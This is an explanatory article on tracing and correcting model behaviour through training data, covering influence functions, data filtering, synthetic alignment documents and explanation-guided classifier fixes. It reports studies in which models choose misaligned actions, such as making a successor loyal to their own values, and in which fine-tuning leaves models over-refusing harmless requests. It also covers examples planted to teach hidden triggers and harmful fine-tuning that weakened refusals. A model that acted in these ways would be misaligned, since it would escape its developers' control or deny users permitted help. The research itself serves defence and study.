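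*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier was deliberately simple, because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of image that the filter had made rarer.

In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also reports that, on examples where it had found bias, fine-tuning with the weights brought the model's output much closer to that of the unfiltered model, but it gives no figures for this.

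The method is meant only to restore the original balance, including the original surplus of male executives. It can't bring back a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, and the remaining images have to represent the lost ones too, which increases variance as in the example with capitals. The filters removed roughly 5% of images, and most of those had not broken any rule. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company made its filters less selective for the next version, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

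### More documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can also increase the share of text that shows the behaviour it wants. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether the way documents portray AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web data. Another was trained on data from which most discussion of AI had been removed, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

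The test gave the models a choice between two actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions mainly from articles and wrote synthetic documents about the situations in them. They wrote no such documents for 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

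| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| More documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| More documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the better test because a model could do well on the article questions by remembering what the AI had done in similar situations. Each article question had an average of about 2,800 documents on such situations for each kind of behaviour. Adding positive documents also improved results on the textbook questions, but adding negative ones did not worsen them. Deletion helped on both sets, though much less than adding positive documents.

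Much of the benefit remained after post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training). With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with positive documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary data. The model trained with extra negative documents also ended up less misaligned than the one trained with ordinary data, which may be another case of bad examples making later correction easier. But Tice and colleagues also report that some other ways of adding negative documents caused lasting harm.

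The positive documents can be added late in base-model training. When 500 million tokens of them were added in the last 1%, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points with positive documents, and the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

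Each model had only one pretraining run. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training was also simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety data mostly covered other risks, such as toxic requests. More targeted post-training might have narrowed the gap.

Tice and colleagues call their method upsampling, but adding synthetic documents also gives the model new content, which reweighting existing data can't do. Many of these documents explained why an AI considered a harmful action and rejected it. Other language models wrote them, so some of those models' judgement may have passed into the new one. Of the four main models, the one with discussion of AI removed from its training data comes closest to showing the effect of weight alone, since the blocklist gave flagged documents a weight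 of zero. To separate the effects of weight and new content, researchers could repeat existing documents about well-behaved AI until they reached the same 1% share, then compare the resulting model with the one trained on synthetic documents.

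## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it

Before developers can reweight, rewrite or delete the examples behind a behaviour, they have to find them. The direct way is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes, but testing each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples this way would take 64,000 training runs. Training data attribution gives each example a score that estimates its effect without retraining the model for each one, so developers can inspect or change the examples with the highest scores.

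### The influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. The developer chooses a measure of the behaviour, *f*, such as the log-probability of a slanderous answer. The influence function then predicts how *f* would change if one training example's weight changed slightly.

Let *J* be the average loss over all *N* training examples, and give example *i* a small extra weight ε. Training now looks for the parameters that minimise:

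*J* + ε × loss_i

At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

gradient of *J* + ε × gradient of loss_i = 0

If ε rises slightly above zero, the parameters have to move until the two terms cancel again. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which the gradient of *J* changes as the parameters move. So:

*H* × (parameter change per unit of ε) + gradient of loss_i = 0

Solving for the parameter change and multiplying by the gradient of *f* gives the influence function:

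influence of *i* on *f* = −(gradient of *f*) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of loss_i)

The gradient of the example's loss describes how the example pushes on the parameters. The inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, converts that push into a movement, which is large where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply, because moving far there would raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient of *f* converts the movement into a change in behaviour. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should increase *f*.

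Each example has a weight of 1/*N* in the average loss, so deleting one changes its weight by ε = −1/*N*. The predicted effect of deletion is therefore −influence / *N*.

### The mean of 1, 2 and 9

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. If the behaviour measure is θ, its gradient is 1. The Hessian of the average loss is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5.

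The influence of the 9 is −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5, so deleting it should change the mean by −5/3, or about −1.67. The remaining values, 1 and 2, have a mean of 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5.

The estimate is too small because it extends a straight line from the starting point. The exact change in the mean is 5ε / (1 + ε), which the influence function approximates as 5ε. The two nearly agree for small changes. If the weight of the 9 is cut by a tenth, the estimated decrease in the mean is 0.167 and the actual decrease is 0.172. But deleting the 9 also raises the share of each remaining number from a third to a half, which the straight-line estimate leaves out.

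With 1,000 numbers, the same error would be about 0.1%. A language model is trained on far more examples than that, so the effect of deleting one may be easy to approximate. But developers usually delete thousands at once, and the loss of a neural network has a much more complicated shape than this one.

### Approximations for language models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers often stop earlier, and the Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, adds a positive number to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the calculation possible but changes the answer.

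The Hessian is also enormous. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, which makes about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled the calculation to language models with 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Before that, the largest models it had been applied to were image models with 300 million parameters.

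They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. The gradient for one layer's parameters combines the layer's inputs with the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it can store two small tables instead of one huge one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 281 trillion entries with 34 million. EK-FAC then uses real gradients to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. Luo and colleagues fit each layer separately, which leaves out interactions between layers.

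Some methods need less compute because they calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters, or drop the Hessian. Without the Hessian, the score is the product of two gradients, one for the training example and one for the test answer. TracIn adds up these products over several points in training, and LESS adapts the idea to the optimisers developers use for fine-tuning.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested three gradient-based estimates of influence on models with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 ordinary ones raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 0.24% to 90.48%. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20. A random guess would be right 8% of the time. The three estimates were right 0.1%, 0.3% and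 7.3% of the time on Llama 2, and between 10.0% and 21.2% of the time on Mistral. In one error, an estimate traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper.

Li, Zhao and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The last problem would remain even with an exact inverse Hessian. The formula converts parameter changes into a change in *f*, but *f* is usually the probability of one particular answer, which can change without affecting whether the model complies.

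### Comparing activations

The same study also ranked training examples by how similar the model's activations were on the training text and the test text. The top example was harmful 97.7% of the time on Llama 2 and 96.0% on Mistral. But only 51.3% of the top 20 were harmful on Llama 2 and 16.1% on Mistral, which matters to a developer who wants to find every harmful example.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers added gradients to the comparison. They take the gradient with respect to the model's activations instead of its parameters, so it describes how the internal representation would have to change to produce the answer. Each example gets one long list of numbers, made of the activation at the last token of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the answer. The score is:

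score = cosine of the angle between the training example's list and the test example's list

In one test, researchers planted harmful examples in a larger set of ordinary ones. On Llama 2, 99.6% of the 100 examples the method ranked highest were harmful, compared with 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for a standard influence function. With examples that taught a hidden trigger, the figures were 99.9%, 8.5% and 5.3%. The method can also score each token of a training answer, which could help a developer find the one false statement in a long article, correct or mask it, and keep the rest.

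These tests favour methods based on similarity, because the planted examples resembled the test cases and little else in the data did. A real corpus contains many texts that resemble a bad answer without having caused it, such as a historian's article that quotes the 1912 pamphlet. To find out whether the selected examples contributed to the answer, a developer has to change them and retrain the model.

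### Removing the photographs that hurt one group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) traces the behaviour of a classifier to its training examples. The classifier labels celebrities as young or old. In its 50,000 training photographs, most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. With ordinary training, it was 56.7% accurate on the group it classified worst. Balancing the groups by discarding photographs from the larger ones would remove 30,000 photographs.

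Their method uses TRAK, which compresses gradients and averages the results from many models, to estimate the effect of each training photograph on each validation photograph. It assumes that these effects simply add up:

predicted margin on photograph *z* = sum of τ_i(*z*) over all training photographs *i*

The margin is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct label, and τ_i(*z*) is the contribution of photograph *i*. Averaging over the validation photographs in group *g* gives τ_i(*g*). The method then combines the groups, with more weight on those where the model does badly:

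score of *i* = sum over groups of e^(loss_g) × τ_i(*g*) / sum over groups of e^(loss_g)

A photograph with a negative score probably hurts the weaker groups. Jain and colleagues removed these photographs and retrained, which raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Balancing the groups by discarding photographs reached 68.5%, and group-robust training reached 74.8%. Unlike those two methods, their method needed group labels only for the validation photographs.

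The paper reports that removing about 10,000 photographs was enough to correct the bias. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, likewise says the method removed about 20,000 fewer photographs than balancing. Elsewhere the paper says the method removes 2.4 times fewer, which would make the difference about 17,500.

Photographs of "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows scored particularly low. Many photographs in the lowest-scoring categories were mislabelled, and a developer could correct the labels instead of deleting the photographs. Removing the five worst categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy only to 68.4%, so scoring individual photographs was more useful than identifying suspicious categories.

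The scores came from 100 models, each trained on half of the data. Training that many models is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

### Preference pairs behind a harmful behaviour

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B with a method that takes much less compute. They had noticed that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The model almost always refused such requests before preference training, but complied with 7.63% of them afterwards.

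They first ran old and new answers to the same prompts through the model as it was before preference training:

behaviour direction = average activation for the new answer − average activation for the old answer

They averaged this over 150 prompts. Adding the direction to the earlier model's activations raised its compliance from 0% to as much as 29%, which suggests that the direction had captured the behaviour. Then they computed a direction for each of the 378,341 preference pairs:

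pair direction = average activation for the preferred answer − average activation for the rejected answer

A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Another language model had graded the answers, and evidently gave the worse answer the higher grade in some pairs.

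The table shows the rate of harmful answers after retraining. For the last two columns, Xiao and Aranguri kept the pairs but switched which answer was preferred.

| How they ranked the pairs | Top 3,000 removed | Top 30,000 removed | Top 3,000 switched | Top 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 4.96% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | 3.48% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 3.73% |
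| Activations | 5.13% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 1.66% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation method reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching them reduced harmful answers by 78%. Switching random pairs also gave a reduction of about 35%, so part of the 78% may have little to do with attribution. The gradient and language-model judge rankings were better for removing only a few thousand pairs. The activation method was the cheapest, at an estimated $30 compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language-model judge.

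Removal had little effect on other abilities, but switching 30,000 pairs lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.8% to 11.2%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing everything the four most suspect models had contributed reduced harmful answers by up to 85%. The error ranges cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs, and the study covers only one behaviour in one family of models.

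### When removing the top examples makes little difference

Other behaviours have been much harder to remove. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) describes attempts to remove seven behaviours from a version of OLMo 3, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers fine-tuned the midtrained model on about 25,000 examples, ranked the examples for each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

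For most behaviours, removing the training examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, activations, probes or a language-model judge reduced the behaviour little more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding them to a training set of programming problems brought it back.

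Rosser and Lee checked their methods on an easier problem, a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the whole mixture caused emergent misalignment. They then used each method to remove 6,000 examples.

| How they chose the 6,000 | Share that was risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
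| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Most of the methods could find a concentrated cause, but the influence function was again little better than chance. It removed more risky advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. The number of bad examples a method finds is therefore an imperfect guide to the effect of retraining.

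The failures on OLMo 3 may have occurred because the behaviours come from weak effects spread over nearly all the fine-tuning data, or because the model had learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character that almost any conversational training would bring out. Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation. Training on programming problems alone also produced the behaviours, though some more weakly, and OLMo 3's midtraining data already included instruction-following examples. Removal worked somewhat better when they started from the model before midtraining. Their models were small, quickly trained versions of the published one, so full-scale training might give different results.

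### Rewriting the answers instead

Luo and colleagues offer another explanation for such failures. Influence functions may select useful examples, but deleting or reweighting those examples may be a poor way to use them. In a September 2026 study, they kept the selection fixed and varied how they used the examples.

The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Their measure *f* was the average log-probability of short abstaining replies to 300 such questions. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and scored every example with EK-FAC. Then they took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest scores or the 1,600 with the lowest, changed them in one of four ways, and retrained:

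- deleted them
- doubled their weight
- replaced their answers with statements that the model cannot answer
- replaced their answers with statements that it is willing to help

In one low-scoring example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer gives a vague comparison. Rewriting that answer, rather than just deleting it, uses the same question to teach the model to abstain.

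Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a clear pattern either. Rewriting the examples' answers to abstain increased abstention, and rewriting them to attempt the question reduced it. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable test questions after the researchers rewrote answers to encourage abstention.

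| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples worked better than rewriting random ones on all four models, so the selection was useful. On OLMo 2 7B, however, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77.0% to 67.7% when the lowest-scoring examples were rewritten.

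Luo and colleagues also used a linear probe for unanswerable questions to choose examples. Rewriting these with willing answers reduced abstention about as much as rewriting influential examples did, but rewriting them with abstaining answers increased it much less, probably because many of those examples already had abstaining answers. On the smallest model, choosing examples by influence score had stronger lasting effects than choosing them by TRAK or simple gradient comparisons. Scores from that model also worked on the other three, so a developer might be able to score the data with a small model and train a large one.

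The results for safety refusals were more mixed. On OLMo 2 7B, replacing the highest-scoring examples' answers with refusals raised the score on harmful jailbreak prompts from 0.792 to 0.880, while doing the same to random examples barely changed it. The score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. The choice of examples made little difference to the jailbreak score when the answers were replaced with compliant ones, as it fell to 0.334 for the highest-scoring examples and 0.346 for random ones.

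This is good evidence that influence scores can be useful even when deletion fails. It is weaker evidence for the influence function itself, which predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, because those predictions were unreliable in this study too. Rewriting an example gives it a new gradient, which the original score was not based on. The scores seem useful for finding questions where a different answer would change the behaviour, even if the original answer did little to cause it.

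The choice of treatment can't explain every failure either. Rosser and Lee also tried changing the content of examples by stripping the bold markers from their training data, and the model used bold as often as before. However, a reader who tried a quick replication reported in the comments on their post that removing bold from the right data did help. The reader also found that the model used bold far more often before fine-tuning than the post had reported. The two sets of test questions may have differed, so this result remains unsettled.

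### Joint effects, missing causes and useful examples

An attribution score usually describes one example at a time, and adding up these scores can give a badly wrong estimate of a group's effect. For example, the mean of 1, 2 and 9 is 4. The influence function predicts that deleting the 1 raises the mean by 1 and deleting the 2 raises it by 0.67, for a total of 1.67. But deleting both raises the mean by 5, from 4 to 9. Even the exact effects of deleting each number separately, 1.5 and 1, add up to only half of that change.

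Repetition causes a similar problem in text. If 500 forum posts repeat the pamphlet's accusation, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model can learn the accusation from the other 499. Each post could therefore get a score near zero, even though the posts together explain the behaviour. A developer can test for this by removing groups of similar examples and retraining.

Attribution also ranks only the examples it receives, and some example always comes first. If a developer searches the fine-tuning data for the cause of a behaviour that the model learned in midtraining, the ranking will look the same as if the cause were there. It is therefore essential to compare removing the top-ranked examples with removing an equal number of random ones. Another useful check is to train on an unrelated part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with programming problems. If the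 behaviour still appears, it probably has causes elsewhere.

A high score doesn't mean an example is bad. The 9 could be a typing error or the only accurate measurement of the three, and its influence is 5 in both cases. A historian's article that quotes the pamphlet's accusation might make the model more likely to repeat it, while also teaching the model why it is false. Someone has to read the highest-scoring examples to decide whether to delete, correct or keep them. In the OLMo 2 data, reading them showed that the labels were reversed, so the developers could have kept the pairs and corrected the labels.

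## Correcting classifiers with explanations of their inputs

Training data attribution identifies whole examples, but often only one part of an example causes the problem. Other explainability techniques score the parts of a single input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a comment, by how much each affected the model's decision. If a misleading part scores highly, the developer can keep the example and train the model to rely on the rest of it. Researchers have mostly studied this with classifiers, and several papers discuss the same case, a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's mark.

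### A mark in the corner of the photograph

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. Both were very accurate on the test photographs. One, a neural network, identified horses mainly from the horse and rider. The other, an older design based on Fisher vectors, relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source mark. The dataset's makers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that horse pictures there very often had a copyright watermark.

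Two checks confirmed the problem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the mark out of horse photographs, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Test accuracy couldn't reveal this reliance on the mark, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Researchers call such reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to cues from its master.

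### Scoring the parts of an input

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours each pixel by its score. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the classifier's score for "horse" with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, which shows how sensitive the "horse" score is to each pixel. A variant called integrated gradients averages this gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank picture to the real one.

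Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer:

relevance passed to neuron *j* = (contribution of *j* / sum of all contributions) × relevance of the neuron above

If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and two neurons below it contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive 4 and 2. Once the process reaches the image, the pixel scores add up to the output.

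LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on any classifier because it needs no access to the model's internals. It hides or changes different chunks of the photograph, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the chunks still visible. The simple model's coefficients are the scores. LIME is slow, however. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) measured about 1.5 seconds per explanation for small images of digits, compared with 0.000045 seconds for a gradient.

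SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that part is added, over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the score for "horse" is 0 with everything hidden, 0.3 with only the horse visible, 0.8 with only the mark visible, and 0.9 with both. The mark adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.7. The horse adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to the full score of 0.9. SHAP has to approximate because many parts can be added in too many orders to try them all.

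### Penalising reliance on the mark

A developer can turn such an explanation into a correction in four steps:

1. Produce heatmaps for a sample of photographs.
2. Have someone who knows the subject outline the region that should not matter, in this case the mark.
3. Retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on that region.
4. Test the new classifier on photographs where the mark no longer goes with horses.

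For the third step, Ross and colleagues add a squared input gradient to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × sum of (∂*S*/∂*x*_d)² over all outlined pixels *d*

*S* = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_K

Here *p*₁ to *p*_K are the probabilities of the *K* classes, *x*_d is the value of pixel *d*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when a small change to the outlined pixels would change the model's probabilities a lot. The loss also includes the common penalty on large parameters.

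A classifier with only two inputs shows what this does. Suppose it computes the probability of "horse" from the strength of the mark and from how horse-like the shapes are:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × mark + *b* × shape))

The gradient of *S* with respect to the mark is then *a*(1 − 2*p*). If *a* is 4 and *p* is 0.9, the squared gradient is 10.24. Halving *a* while *p* stays the same cuts this to 2.56. The usual loss still pushes *p* up because the photograph does show a horse, so training can best reduce the total loss by lowering *a* and raising *b*. The photograph keeps its correct label, and the classifier can still learn about horses from it, which would be impossible if it were deleted. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty to erasing the outlined pixels because people's outlines may be imprecise.

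The penalty only works on models with usable gradients, such as neural networks. Some of these have also learned the mark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a neural network, trained on the same photographs, for which the mark was highly relevant. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a different kind of model trained to tell horses from other images responded strongly to the marks, as well as to bars, grids and fences.

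Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each image. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% accurate in testing. Outlining the squares in the training images raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal digits. In an experiment with simpler coloured images, outlining about 5% of the training images was enough to switch the network from one rule to another. Fifty images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

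Choosing λ is difficult because validation images usually contain the same misleading cue, so a model that still relies on the cue may get the best validation score. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the usual loss. If the penalty is much larger, the model does no better than guessing.

They also offer a method for when nobody knows what to outline. It trains a model, finds the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another model with a penalty for relying on those pixels. Repeating this produces models that use different cues, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, one extra round restored normal accuracy, though some later models went back to using the grey squares.

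A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to a pixel, so a network could have a low penalty and still respond when the whole mark appears or disappears. Cues such as colour or blur also have no region to outline. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its method of training on human explanations beat gradient penalties on all three datasets with misleading cues that it tested.

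### Counterexamples and concept suppression

Another solution is to add cars with the mark, labelled "car", so that the mark no longer predicts the answer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate such pictures, called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes a photograph of a car just enough that the classifier classifies it as a horse, and a person then inspects the result. If the car has only gained a mark, the developer adds the picture to the training data, labelled "car". If the car has become a horse, the developer discards the picture. The developer then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

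The method tracks progress with:

feedback accuracy = altered pictures whose subject really changed / all altered pictures

Nobody has to know the cue in advance, and the method can work even if every horse photograph has the mark and no other photograph does. It can also reveal cues that heatmaps miss, such as scale, colour or the absence of something. But it needs a good image generator and someone to judge thousands of pictures. In experiments, a model trained on data without the cue can replace that person.

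Concept suppression works on the activations instead. The developer finds a direction for the mark by subtracting average activations, as Xiao and Aranguri did for harmful compliance, here using horse photographs with and without the mark. Using only horses keeps the direction from also representing horses. After scaling the direction to length one (*v*), the developer inserts a step that replaces every activation *a* with:

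*a* − *v* × (*v* · (*a* − *z*))

Here *z* is the average activation for horses without the mark. Every photograph now has the same value along the mark direction, so the classifier can't use that direction to tell photographs apart. The correction may need no retraining, but it also changes activations for clean photographs, and it damages useful information if the mark direction overlaps with a real feature of horses. It also applies to every class, even though a cue such as snow is misleading for wolves but reasonable for ski slopes.

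A gentler version fine-tunes the model with a penalty on (gradient of the class score · *v*)². This resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it applies to a concept instead of a region, so it can handle colour or blur. The developer can also restrict it to certain classes.

### Hate-speech classifiers

For text, the parts of an input are words. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a classifier from treating words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as evidence of hate. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on 22,036 posts from the social network Gab, of which 1,941 were labelled "hateful".

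Explaining every word in every post would take too long, so during the first 1,000 training steps they used a cheaper measure to find suspicious words:

false-positive share of a word = harmless posts with the word that the model calls hateful / all posts with the word

Words that repeatedly scored above 0.65 became candidates. A candidate may only appear alongside the word that is actually responsible, so Cai and colleagues also measured how much the model's output fell when they removed the candidate, averaged over variations of the surrounding text. Words with an average importance above 0.45 went on the correction list.

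The list contained 12 of the 25 words on an earlier, hand-made list, and it added "immigrant" and "liberal". It also included "nazi" and an obscenity, which can be real signs of hate. It missed "transgender" and "homosexual" because the method only picks out words that cause false alarms, and the model was mostly correct when it relied on these two.

In the next 1,000 steps, training added a penalty:

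λ × |prediction − true label| × (importance of the word)²

The penalty applied only to misclassified posts that contained a listed word. The last 1,000 steps had no penalty so the classifier could recover. The table shows averages over ten runs on a test set of 2,755 posts, 264 of them hateful.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 41.5% | 59.2% | 48.6% |
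| Hand-made list, penalty throughout | 86.9% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 44.9% |
| Automatic list, three stages | 89.1% | 45.1% | 52.5% | 48.0% |

A classifier that labeled every post harmless would be 90.4% accurate, so the other columns matter more than accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, the three-stage method wrongly flagged roughly 50 fewer harmless posts but missed about 17 more hateful ones.

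The evidence on fairness is weaker. For words on the hand-made list, the average false-positive share was about 0.3 with ordinary training and 0.1 with the penalty. For the automatic list, it was close to zero by the end of training. But Cai and colleagues had used this measure to choose the words, and they didn't compare error rates for posts about different groups. They also found that the correction spread to related words. Penalising "muslims" and "islam", for instance, made "islamic" less important too. That helps with words the list missed, but it could also make the classifier rely less on words it needs.

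### Four separate claims

People who say that an explanation "works" may mean quite different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test on the horse classifier |
|---|---|
| The explanation is plausible | Does the heatmap highlight what a person would expect to matter? |
| It is faithful to the model | Does the score for "horse" change when the highlighted part changes? |
| It helps a person find the fault | Are people who see heatmaps more likely to reject this classifier? |
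| Acting on it fixes the fault | Does the retrained classifier recognise horses without the mark, and cars with it? |

The heatmap that highlighted the corner was useful because it was faithful to the classifier and looked wrong to a person. One that covered the horse's body would have been plausible but unfaithful. The Ferrari test is evidence that the heatmap was faithful, but not that an ordinary developer would have spotted the mark. Pradhan and Li, in *Human-in-the-loop Bias Mitigation in Data Science*, argue that generating explanations and reporting bias are not enough to find and correct the sources of bias, and that people also have to repair the data.

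### Heatmaps of a randomised model

A faithful explanation should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

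Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, barely changed when the parameters became random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model. It could therefore outline the horse in a photograph even if the network had learned nothing, and a developer might take this as proof that the network recognises horses.

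After the top layers were randomized, the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients no longer matched the originals. The heatmap still showed a bird's outline, though, so someone judging by eye could easily miss the change.

Later work qualifies these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the explanations from a version of SHAP for neural networks do change when the network's parameters are randomized. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

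### Cues that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and did not notice that the neural network, which had seemed sound, partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that software adds to make images square. They discovered this only with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can review a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures.

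In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital stamp, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of X-rays or dog photographs, and trained classifiers that relied on this cue. To confirm that the classifiers relied on the cue, they ran a check much like the Ferrari test. They added the cue to other images and checked that the classifiers switched their answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

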